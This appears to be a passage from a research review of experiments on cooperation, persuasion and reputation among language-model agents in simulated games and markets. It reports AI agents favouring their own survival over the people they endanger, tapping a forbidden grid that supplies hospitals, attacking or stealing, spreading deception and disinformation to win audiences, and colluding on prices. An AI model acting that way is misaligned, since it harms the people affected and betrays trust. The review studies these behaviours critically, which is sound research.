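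The main experiments included no ethical agents, so they show that reputation can steer self-interested agents without one. An ethical agent could still make the reports more reliable. Sending a message has no direct effect on the recipient's payoff, so a selfish recipient has little reason to be truthful.

An ethical agent that refuses to help defectors also needs others to understand why. A basic reputation score based only on whether an agent cooperated would count its refusal as defection, so it could lose business, as tit-for-tat players did after punishing. Zhu and colleagues describe norms under which an agent's reputation also depends on whom it helps, so that helping a defector can count against the helper. Senders can include the same information about a partner's reputation in written gossip.

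### RepuNet

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines gossip with the choice of partners. In its system, RepuNet, each agent writes a description and a score from −1 to 1 for every agent it meets, and for how it thinks others see it. Agents use these reputations to decide which connections to make or break, and can pass their opinions on to other agents.

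The tests used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some prompted to put the group first and others to put themselves first. The scenarios were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary programme to save energy, and an investment game in which one agent could break an agreement to share the returns. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
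|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites an increase from 0.19 to 0.85 in public goods games. The figure is correct, but it comes from the energy programme alone, and the increases in the other two scenarios were larger. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

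The rates cover all 20 agents, so they don't measure steering directly, but they do limit how often each type of agent could have cooperated. If half the agents were self-interested, a group rate of 0.93 would mean that those agents cooperated at least 86% of the time. The rate of 0.09 without reputations would mean that the prosocial agents cooperated at most 18% of the time, so most of them stopped cooperating too.

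It is less clear how RepuNet produced the change. Agents that mostly cooperated formed dense clusters and cut off agents with poor reputations, so the risk of losing partners may have kept the selfish agents cooperative. But RepuNet also made every agent write about its own reputation after each encounter, and that prompt alone may encourage good behaviour. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the written reputations but pairing agents at random.

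### False reports, new identities and missing alternatives

Reputation gives agents an incentive only if reports are accurate enough. Suppose that each report in the donation game is correct with probability a, and that donors go by the latest one. Giving then raises an agent's chance of a good report from 1 − a to a, so it pays if

γb(2a − 1) ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and full weight on the next round, at least two-thirds of reports must be correct. If only half are correct, they carry no information and the incentive disappears. Zhu and colleagues report that ALIGN withstood false and coordinated gossip because agents compared messages with their own experience. An agent with little experience has less to compare messages with.

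Reports can mislead even when nobody lies. About 90% of the gossip in Ren and colleagues' energy programme was positive, so a newcomer would hear much more about whom to trust than whom to avoid. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), language-model agents with different moral outlooks judged one another by their observed actions, sometimes wrongly, and other agents exploited those that were moral towards everyone. Agents may also behave well only around those who will report on them. Stanford News (2024) describes a simulation in which 18% of agents ended up as opportunists, cooperating only with known gossips.

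Newcomers have no record at all, and any rule for treating them has a cost. Ng and Shen's simulated market of 18 language-model traders shows the problem. In one condition, every trader has a public score that starts at 1 and changes after each trade:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for an honest trade and 0 for a defection. A trader that cheats seven times in a row falls to 0.48 and needs 23 honest trades to get back to 0.95. If it could return under a new identity, a trick known as whitewashing, it would have a perfect score at once. Starting newcomers at 0 would remove this advantage, but an honest newcomer would then look worse than a trader that had just cheated seven times, and would need seven honest trades to reach 0.52. The traders in this market can also see how many trades each agent has made, which helps them tell a newcomer from an established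 partner but not an honest newcomer from a returning cheat.

Even an accurate reputation has little effect if the cheated trader has no other supplier. Traders in this market produce one good at a cost of 1 per unit and need two others, each worth 3 per unit. A trader that swaps one unit with a supplier gains 2 if the supplier delivers and loses 1 if it doesn't. A rational trader with only one possible supplier will therefore keep trading as long as that supplier delivers more than a third of the time, even if its record of cheating is widely known.

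An honest competitor would change this, since customers could gain the full 2 points per trade elsewhere. Ng and Shen gave every trader at least three possible suppliers of each good it needed, but the network was fixed in most conditions, so a trader whose suppliers all cheated couldn't look for others. An ethical supplier has the most influence in such a market if it has enough goods to serve the customers that leave its rivals, because any it can't serve still have to trade with the cheats.

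## Persuasion between language-model agents

A language-model agent with no goods to trade and no power to fine anybody can still tell the others what they stand to lose and ask them to act differently. In the most direct test of steering by argument, *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to argue for cooperation and put it in teams with untrained models.

### One trained agent in a team of five

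In the Red-Black Game, two teams play ten rounds, and in each round each team chooses Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). Each team gains 3 points if both choose Black and loses 3 if both choose Red. If only one chooses Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Red therefore earns a team 3 points more than Black whatever the other team does. Points are multiplied by 3 in round 5, by 5 in round 8 and by 10 in round 10, so the game is equivalent to 25 ordinary rounds. The two teams together can earn at most 25 × 6 = 150 points, which requires both to choose Black every round.

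The five members of a team speak in turn, and each gives a recommendation with reasons that the whole team can read. Then all five vote at once and the majority decides. Before the next round, the program deletes the discussion and keeps only the results.

In the main experiments, the other team was a script that always chose Red. A team that always chooses Black against this script loses 150 points, while a team that always chooses Red loses 75. Choosing Black raises the two teams' combined total from −150 to 0, but the other team gets all of the benefit. A trained agent that persuades its teammates to choose Black therefore makes them worse off.

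This result is less remarkable because most of the teammates had prompts that gave them a goal wider than their own interest. Hsing and colleagues tested the agents in three scenarios held out of training: an abstract version of the game, a trade dispute and a shared cluster of computer chips. In the last two, the prompt sets the total for both sides as every agent's primary objective. Choosing Black always adds 6 points to that total, so an agent that followed the instruction would never choose Red. In the abstract version, the goal is "maximum total points", without specifying whose. Untrained teams still chose Black in only 24.8% of rounds. The trained agent may have succeeded largely by reminding its teammates of a goal they already had.

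Hsing and colleagues made the trained agent from Qwen3-14B, the least cooperative of seven models they had compared. Kimi-K2, the most cooperative, wrote the training examples while playing 10,000 simulated games in five other scenarios, such as climate policy and vaccine sharing. The researchers told it to answer teammates' points, reason about the combined outcome, keep cooperating after being exploited, and persuade instead of retaliating. Every example had to end with a vote to cooperate. Fine-tuning on these examples taught Qwen3-14B to cooperate unconditionally and to argue for cooperation.

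Teams of one trained agent and four untrained copies of Qwen3-14B chose Black in 62.2% of rounds, compared with 95.6% for teams of five trained agents. The effect of a single trained agent depended heavily on the scenario. In a separate set of runs, adding one raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the chip scenario but only from 32% to 36% in the trade dispute, where the prompt includes a warning not to be "the sucker at this table".

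Larger teams were easier to influence. Teams of ten and fifteen chose Black in 98% to 100% of rounds when a fifth of their members were trained. Hsing and colleagues suggest that each argument reaches more agents in a larger team, and that agents convinced by it then repeat it.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on general reasoning problems instead. Teams with zero to five of these agents cooperated 25%, 41%, 35%, 30%, 29% and 31% of the time. Since cooperation did not keep rising as they added more, Hsing and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the content of the cooperative examples. That is convincing for teams with several trained agents. With only one, however, the generic training raised cooperation by 16 percentage points, compared with 37 for the cooperative training. The 16-point rise may be noise, but the control doesn't rule out that any differently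 trained teammate would make a team defect less.

Agents can also be persuasive without fine-tuning. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro did better than the fine-tuned agent when given a short prompt to value everyone's welfare equally, although Kimi-K2 did worse with such a prompt.

### The trained agent's own vote

The trained agent also votes, so the team's choices can change even if no teammate changes its vote. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large this effect could be. If untrained agents vote independently and their team chooses Black 24.8% of the time, each agent votes Black about 36% of the time. If one of them is replaced with an agent that always votes Black, the team chooses Black whenever at least two of the other four do, which happens 45% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for the other models, using averages over the three scenarios in every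 row except the last.

| Untrained teammates | What the trained agent argues for | No trained agent | One, counting only its vote | One, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Cooperation | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cooperation | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Cooperation | 41% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Defection | 62% | 41% | 13% |

On these assumptions, the vote accounts for about half of the rise with Qwen and most of the rise with Mistral. The assumptions are crude because agents that have just talked to each other probably don't vote independently. If they tend to vote the same way, a single extra vote matters less and persuasion must account for more of the rise.

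For the experiment in the last row, Hsing and colleagues reversed the training by having the same teacher write arguments for defection. They fine-tuned an agent on these arguments and placed it among untrained Llama agents. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%, much further than the agent's own vote would explain. These teams were at least as open to arguments for defection as to arguments for cooperation, so the result gives no reason to think that ethical agents have an advantage in persuasion.

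Hsing and colleagues counted how often untrained agents changed their intended vote after the discussion, which is direct evidence about the teammates and so better than a calculation. With one trained agent in the team, there were 61 changes from Red to Black and 28 in the other direction. With four trained agents, there were 37 changes from Red to Black and none in the other direction. The number of untrained agents fell from four to one, so the net number of changes to Black per untrained agent rose from about 8 to 37, assuming the same number of rounds in both conditions. There is no count for teams without a trained agent, so some of these changes might have happened in any discussion.

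The clearest evidence of steering comes from a public goods game with no team vote, in which Hsing and colleagues measured only the untrained agents' contributions. These averaged 58.5 without trained agents, 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. The first trained agent raised the others' contributions by 7.3 points, and the fourth by only 1.6. The untrained agents did change their own behaviour, but the effect was modest compared with the 37 points in the Red-Black Game. Part of it may also come from the trained agents' example rather than from persuasion, since Hu and colleagues' programs affected contributions without sending any messages.

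### What happened when the trained agents were silent

Hsing and colleagues tried to separate argument from example by letting the trained agents announce that they would vote Black but not give reasons. The reported cooperation rate fell to 38% with one trained agent and to 50% with three or four. They conclude that persuasion drives the effect.

The 50% is odd because three agents out of five are a majority, so the team would have chosen Black every time if all three had voted as they announced. Trained agents do sometimes vote Red, since teams with three of them chose Black in only 89% of rounds even when they could speak, but 89% is still far above 50%.

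The scores suggest another explanation. Each time either team chooses Black instead of Red, the combined total rises by 6 points times the round's multiplier. If W is the combined total, the average share of Black choices across *both* teams, counting each round by its multiplier, must therefore be

(150 + W)/300.

| Trained agents | Cooperation when they speak | Reported cooperation when muted | Combined score when muted | Average of both teams implied by the score |
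|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | −31 | 40% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | −13 | 46% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The last column matches the reported rates almost exactly. Hsing and colleagues define the cooperation rate as one team's share of Black choices, but the muted figures look like averages over two teams. If one team always chose Black and the other always chose Red, the average would be exactly 50% and the score would be 0. The trained majority would have voted Black throughout.

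If the other team did always choose Red, the muted team cooperated at twice the reported rates, or about 76%, 88%, 100% and 100%, which are higher than the rates with speech. In that case, muting the trained agents did not reduce cooperation, and a bare announcement worked as well as an argument. Alternatively, both teams may have cooperated at nearly the same rate in every row, which would leave the trained majority's behaviour unexplained. Each team's votes would show which explanation is right. Without them, the mute test is poor evidence that reasons matter more than example.

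### Persuasion in pairs

Hsing and colleagues also used Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents on a grid gather sugar and spice. Every agent consumes both and starves if it runs out of either. Half need mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so they can benefit from trading. When two agents meet, they talk and negotiate in private, and then each either honours or breaks the deal.

In this simulation, trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and untrained agents 21.6%, though both had a prompt telling them to exploit others. The trained and untrained agents were in separate populations, so the trained agents had no targets to influence. The difference shows that the training carried over to a new game, but it doesn't measure influence. It isn't clear evidence of ethical behaviour either, because an agent that wants to be rich also has reason to complete trades that benefit it, and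 the trained agents may have been better at finding such trades.

A second experiment did mix trained and untrained agents. The untrained agents had a neutral prompt, and the trained ones had a prompt telling them to help everyone survive. The table gives the share of encounters that ended in a completed trade.

| Trained share of population | Neutral with trained | Neutral with neutral | Neutral with neutral, steps 61–80 |
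|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Neutral agents usually completed their trades with trained ones. This could happen without steering, because the trained agents were prompted to accept bad deals to save a partner that was about to starve. Trades between two neutral agents are a better measure of steering, and these barely changed until half the population was trained. Even then, the success rate over the whole simulation rose by only 3.4 percentage points.

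The late rise in the success rate to 55.3% may partly reflect which agents were still alive. In the population without trained agents, three-quarters of the agents starved. If those least willing to trade starved first, the success rate would rise even if no agent changed its behavior. Tracking the same agents from start to end would separate this effect from actual changes in behavior.

One reason for the contrast with the Red-Black Game is that untrained agents in Sugarscape encounter trained agents less often. In the Red-Black Game, every untrained agent in a team of five reads the trained agent's argument in every round. Meetings in Sugarscape are random, so when a fifth of the population is trained, only about one meeting in five is with a trained agent. Most of the others are with neutral agents, which often refuse to trade. After each encounter, agents revise written notes about how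 much they value trust and cooperation, so a run of early refusals can make them more suspicious before they meet a trained agent. Majority voting adds to the contrast, because persuading one or two agents can change a whole team's choice in the Red-Black Game but changes only those agents' own trades in Sugarscape.

Hsing and colleagues explain the 50% threshold by saying that a refused trade moves an agent's self-described outlook 0.03 towards selfishness, a completed trade moves it 0.07 towards altruism, and refusals dominate when fewer agents are trained. But these effects would cancel out if 30% of encounters ended in a trade (0.3 × 0.07 = 0.7 × 0.03), and neutral agents traded more often than that in every condition, even among themselves. Something else must have pushed them towards selfishness, perhaps broken deals or the approach of starvation.

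In *Alignment Propagation*, an earlier version of the work, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues attribute the contrast to who can talk to whom. That is plausible, but the two games also differ in payoffs, use of voting and what the agents remember. Playing the Red-Black Game with private messages between pairs would test the explanation properly.

### Discussion in a shared fishery

In GovSim, the fishery simulation that Curvo and colleagues replicated, all agents talk in one group, as in the Red-Black Game, but each decides on its own catch. The original study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), removed the monthly discussion from groups running on four of the better models, and overuse of the resource rose by 22%. With discussion, agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount. When asked to choose an amount alone, no model chose a sustainable one more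 than 30% of the time.

Piatti and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo classify what the agents said. About 54% of utterances were negotiation, 45% shared information or proposed solutions, and only 1% were excuses or punishment. A human checker agreed with 72% of the model's more detailed labels, so these shares are approximate. The agents seem to have relied very little on threats.

Since every agent in these groups ran on the same model with the same instructions, the comparison shows that discussion helps a group but doesn't show that an ethical member can steer a selfish one. Piatti and colleagues came closer to testing this in another experiment, in which four GPT-4o agents shared a resource for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. In one run they describe, the newcomer took a large amount at first and cut back after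 the others talked to it. Such success wasn't reliable, since the share of runs in which the resource lasted all year fell from 53% to 33% with the newcomer.

The newcomer also had a selfish reason to listen. If the lake was full and the other four agents took 10 tons each, it could take at most 60 tons in its first month, which would empty the lake. If it took 10 tons in each of the nine remaining months, it would get 90. The other agents could therefore steer it by explaining that restraint was in its own interest, without making it care about theirs. This kind of persuasion should work on any self-interested agent that can follow the arithmetic, but only in games where restraint gets the agent more.

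In mixed groups of strong and weak models, much depends on timing, because the agents start talking only after the first harvest. Curvo and colleagues found that four DeepSeek-V3 agents saved their fishery from one overfishing GPT-4o-mini agent, but four GPT-4-turbo agents with the same partner lasted only 3.7 months on average. One DeepSeek-V3 agent among four GPT-4o-mini agents lasted 1.3 months. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first harvest and the others take 10 each, the remaining 40 tons grow back to 80, and the fishery can still be saved. If all five take 20, the lake is empty before the discussion starts.

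### Changed aims or changed votes

In one conversation that Curvo and colleagues reproduce, the GPT-4o-mini agent responds to a proposed 10-ton limit by saying that it took 20 tons to get ahead. It adds that it now sees the lake could not recover if everyone did so, and that it will keep to 10 if the others do. Its goal is still to earn as much as it can over the years, but judging by its reply, its view of how to do that has changed.

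A model's choices can change completely even if its stated goal stays the same and nobody argues with it. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) told Llama-3-70B to earn as many points as possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma and varied what it learned about earlier behaviour. After a round of mutual defection, the model never cooperated if told that it and its neighbours had rarely cooperated, and always cooperated if told that they had all cooperated often. A trained agent's speech might also work by changing what its teammates expect from each other.

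To look for a more lasting effect, Hsing and colleagues took teams that had reached stable, high cooperation and replaced the trained agents with untrained ones.

| Trained agents replaced | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 82.5% |

The researchers describe this as partial persistence and warn that they can't fully separate an adopted norm from the influence of the earlier results, which the agents were still shown. Their procedure supports the stronger conclusion that any remaining influence must have come through the record of those results. The untrained models' weights never changed, and the program deleted each discussion after its round. Agents that had received the trained agent's arguments therefore had the same information as their new replacement teammates, which was only the scenario and the record.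 The table fits this conclusion, because cooperation held up best in the teams where three of the five members were new.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining cooperation the trained agents had caused. Hsing and colleagues compare it with untrained teams' 24.8%, but that figure comes from only the three held-out scenarios, and the removal test included others. Cooperation barely fell in the pandemic and AI safety scenarios but fell more in the abstract game and the election scenario. The right comparison would be with untrained teams playing the same scenarios from the start.

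In Sugarscape, the agents' notes could preserve a change of aims. The notes include a score for the agent's outlook, from −1 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). Among neutral agents, this score moved towards altruism only when half the population was trained. But the score may be a poor guide to behaviour. The trained agents that completed 91.5% of their trades still described themselves as selfish, with scores that began at −0.8 and moved by less than 0.05.

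An agent that agrees may change its mind before it has to act. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trains a persuader on simulated donors that can agree to give and then withdraw. Adding a term for changes of mind to the persuader's reward reduced withdrawals. In the Red-Black Game, agents have little time to change their minds because they vote as soon as the discussion ends.

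Hsing and colleagues propose testing agents in a new game after they have met a trained agent, much as Hu and colleagues did with their silent programs. The agents would have to keep a record of the arguments. Their prompt should also set only their own team's points as the goal, unlike the prompts in the trade and chip scenarios. If the agents then chose Black in a known last round, where it loses their team 30 points and can't bring anything in return, the arguments would have changed something besides the agents' expectations.

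## Scarcity, survival and competition

Reciprocity, payment and reputation all steer a self-interested agent by offering it a later benefit. A self-preserving agent, whose payoff is its own survival, may have good reason to refuse, because it must survive long enough to receive that benefit.

### What a survival stake changes

Suppose an ethical agent plays grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its target does best to cooperate if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. Let that chance be 0.9, but add a risk of starvation: each agent survives a round with probability s, and the game ends if either dies. The chance of another round falls to 0.9s², so the target cooperates only if

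0.9s² ≥ 1/2, or s ≥ 0.75.

If each agent has a 30% risk of dying in every round, the target can expect 5.4 points from cooperating throughout and 5.8 from defecting immediately. The ethical agent's promise is as reliable as before, but the target is less likely to benefit from it.

Here the risk of death doesn't depend on what the agents do. Suppose instead that an agent dies if it earns 0 in any round, so cooperating with a defector is fatal and ends the game. The target doesn't know whether its partner plays grim trigger or always defects. The table gives the target's expected total when the chance of another round is 0.9.

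| Target's first move | Partner plays grim trigger, no survival stake | Partner plays grim trigger, 0 points is fatal | Partner always defects, no survival stake | Partner always defects, 0 points is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Defect | 14 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Without the survival stake, cooperating is the target's better first move if it sees at least a 6% chance that its partner will reciprocate. The stake raises that threshold to about 29%. The ethical agent can't easily earn that trust by example, because if it cooperates while the target is still wary, it earns 0 and dies.

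Scarcity can also work in the ethical agent's favour if defection leads to death. Suppose agents need at least 2 points per round to survive, so that mutual defection kills both. If the target betrays a grim-trigger player, the target earns 5 points, but the other player earns 0 and dies, so the target earns nothing more. Cooperating becomes the better choice once the chance of another round reaches 0.4, rather than 0.5. When that chance is 0.9, a target that is unsure of its partner should cooperate if it sees even a 4% chance that the partner reciprocates, because two defectors now earn only 1 point each before dying. GovSim's fishery is somewhat similar, since an agent that empties the lake also ends its own fishing.

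### Four agents and a forbidden grid

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tests how language models behave when they can survive by harming outsiders. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent uses 1 unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently if it runs out. In the scarce version, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5. A shared battery holds another 10, so all four can survive if each draws 2.5, but an agent may draw up to 5 at a time.

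Agents can also talk, give each other power, or tap a city grid for 10 units. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it harms people and is a major ethical violation. In two other versions, each agent starts with 15 or 30 units, which is enough to survive without drawing any power.

Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times in each version. The table gives results for eight of them. Tap counts are averages per run for the whole group.

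| Model | Taps, starting with 30 units | Taps, starting with 10 units | Survival, starting with 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 18.0 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

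The researchers describe three patterns of grid use. Ethical models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly used the grid, even when they were about to shut down. Exploitative models drew on it heavily even when they had plenty of power. Context-dependent models drew on it more when power was scarce. Qwen 2.5 72B belongs to both the exploitative and context-dependent groups. Five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly between versions.

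Self-preservation explains little of the exploitation. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents took about 247 units from the grid when they needed none, and 360 in the scarce version, where the shared battery already covered the shortage. One agent called its power "dangerously low" on turn 5, when it had 16 units and needed fewer than 10 to reach the end. Some of these agents may have miscalculated, and others may have followed the prompt too literally, since it describes their primary goal as surviving by "maintaining your personal power".

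The ethical models failed in a different way. An agent can follow a rule against harming people and still let other agents shut down. Fewer than half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents survived the scarce version, although the battery held enough for all of them. The paper's figures for total power taken imply that the Claude groups used up the whole battery, so they must have divided it unevenly. If two agents draw 5 units each, for example, the other two get nothing, while each of the first two has 2.5 units to spare, exactly what one of the others lacks. No Claude agent gave any power away. Eight of the 11 models made no transfers in the scarce version, and GPT-4o-mini, which made the most, averaged 1.6 per run.

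DECIDE-SIM measures how agents that might be steered behave, but it doesn't test steering, because every group consisted of copies of one model. A steering test would put one ethical agent among three exploitative ones. The ethical agent could explain that 2.5 units each is enough, which might persuade an agent that taps the grid because it has miscalculated. It would have little influence over an agent that taps the grid to get more power, because the grid never runs out and agents can't block or fine each other.

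### Simulated guilt

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to make two of the worst-behaved models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, more ethical. Their module keeps a guilt score and a satisfaction score for each agent. A tap raises guilt by 10, and guilt then falls by 1 per turn. A transfer of power raises satisfaction by 8 for both sides, and time at the discussion table raises it by 5. When a score is high enough, the program adds a sentence to the agent's prompt, such as one saying that it feels guilty and wants to correct its mistake. The table compares this module with a prompt that describes the same feelings from the start.

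| Average taps per run | Gemini, 10 units | Qwen, 10 units | Gemini, 30 units | Qwen, 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.0 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 19.7 |
| Feelings described in the prompt | 8.5 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Guilt and satisfaction module | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Module plus a memory of past guilt | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

The researchers conclude that the module is far more effective than the prompt, but this conclusion rests mainly on Qwen's results under scarcity. When power was plentiful, the prompt alone did slightly better than the module without memory. Most of the module's effect came from guilt. Without it, Gemini's taps in the scarce version rose back to 33.1, whereas removing satisfaction left them at 8.8. The paper also reports that cooperative behaviour rose by over 1,000%. Most of that increase came from messages and invitations, though Gemini's transfers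 also rose from zero to 2.3 per run.

Only an agent's developer or operator can install such a module, but it works by adding a sentence to the model's input, and a message from another agent does the same. Researchers could replace the guilt sentence with a reproach from an ethical neighbour and test whether it reduces taps as much.

### Other survival tests

DECIDE-SIM tells its agents to survive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gives its agents no goal and only describes a grid world where they can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill each other for it. This world resembles the trading simulation Hsing and colleagues used for their trained agents. When food was plentiful, agents often reproduced and shared energy without being told to.

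In a harsher test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when the prompt also described it as a player in a simulation game. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one.

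Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models have absorbed survival habits from human writing and that larger models are more aggressive. The second claim doesn't fit their results well, since neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 attacked in this test. The test also gave an ethical agent almost no way to increase the pair's total survival time. Staying alive costs 1 unit of energy per step, so 40 units give the two agents about 40 steps of life between them, however they share the energy. This makes the game close to constant-sum.

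The researchers also asked agents to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed a poison zone that would kill them "soon", four models complied in only a third of trials. The researchers interpret this as self-preservation overriding the task. The agents may also have doubted that they would live long enough to reach the treasure, in which case going would have neither kept them alive nor completed the task.

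Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Survival Games*, put a robot controlled by a language model in an isolated town with two simulated humans, one of them its owner. Each of the three started with 15 units of food, enough for five days of full meals. Over three runs, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 ethical violations per run, mostly spying, while GPT-4o committed none. But the robots starved after one to three days on average with 8 to 12 units of food uneaten, so these runs reveal little about how a model behaves when food is scarce.

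Chen and colleagues describe a cooperative prompt, which instructs the robot to keep everyone alive, and a self-preservation prompt, which instructs it to put its own survival first. They give no separate results for the second. The sample of their ordinary prompt already tells the robot that avoiding death is its top priority and mentions that it could rob or steal. In a further test, the robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other human had 100. Across ten first-day plans, DeepSeek-R1 committed 36 violations, 17 of them thefts, and o4-mini committed two. Adding an ethical instruction reduced both counts to zero. However, the instruction came from whoever wrote the robot's prompt, and an ethical agent living alongside the robot doesn't have that access.

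*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) uses MoralSim to test models when payoffs conflict with a moral duty. It places repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in stories about topics such as privacy protection and green production, where the selfish move is also plainly wrong. No model acted morally throughout. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B lowest. Models often chose the payoff over the duty in the Prisoner's Dilemma and when their opponent behaved badly. The top score doesn't make GPT-4o-mini a safe choice as the ethical agent in other settings, because groups of GPT-4o-mini agents tapped the forbidden grid about eight times per run and emptied GovSim's lake in the first month.

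The models in these survival tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their rankings are a poor guide to current systems. The closest experiment with newer models is the bankruptcy test by Downes and colleagues (2026). In that test, no agent's withdrawals affected the others, so it can't show whether a 2026 model would harm others to stay alive.

### Competing for customers and votes

An agent can face strong pressure to behave badly without any threat to its survival. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences and measured how else the models' behaviour changed.

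| Setting | Competitive gain | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages don't show how common the behaviour was. A 188.6% increase in disinformation could mean a rise from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to about 58%.

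An ethical agent has particular difficulty steering its rivals in an election. Vote shares always add up to 100%, so one candidate can gain share only if another loses it, and ethics can only limit the methods a candidate uses. Suppose two candidates are level at 50%, and one raises its share by 4.9%, to about 52.5%, through dishonesty. If the other responds in kind, both return to 50% and voters end up worse informed. If the other stays honest, it loses votes and gives its rival no reason to stop. An honest seller has better prospects, because customers who discover that a rival lied to them can shop elsewhere next time.

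### When cooperation between sellers harms buyers

Sellers can also agree not to compete. Imagine two vending machines side by side, selling drinks that cost their owners $1 each. Eight buyers would pay up to $4 for a drink and two would pay up to $2.50. Everyone buys from the cheaper machine, and buyers split evenly if the prices are the same. A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

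| Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' total gain | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2 | $5 and $5 | $17 | $27 |
| One charges $2, the other $3 | $10 and $0 | $17 | $27 |
| Both charge $3 | $8 and $8 | $8 | $24 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging $3 counts as cooperation. Reciprocity could sustain the high price as it can other forms of cooperation. A prosocial seller that counted only the other seller's profit would help keep prices high, since $16 is more than $10. If it also counted the buyers, it would charge $2.

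Cooperation between sellers harms buyers when the sellers gain by making buyers pay more or get less, but sellers can also gain in other ways. If the two owners shared a delivery that cut the cost of a drink to 80 cents but still set their prices separately, they could earn more without taking anything from their customers. Counting all cooperation among the players as success hides this difference, so a test's measure of welfare has to include everyone the game affects.

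Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation of this kind of market. In Vending-Bench, a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year, and its score is its final balance. Futurism describes an Arena version in which several models run machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in a market with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. One of the products was bottled water, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

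Later Claude models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models, and had worse business results. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena market with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

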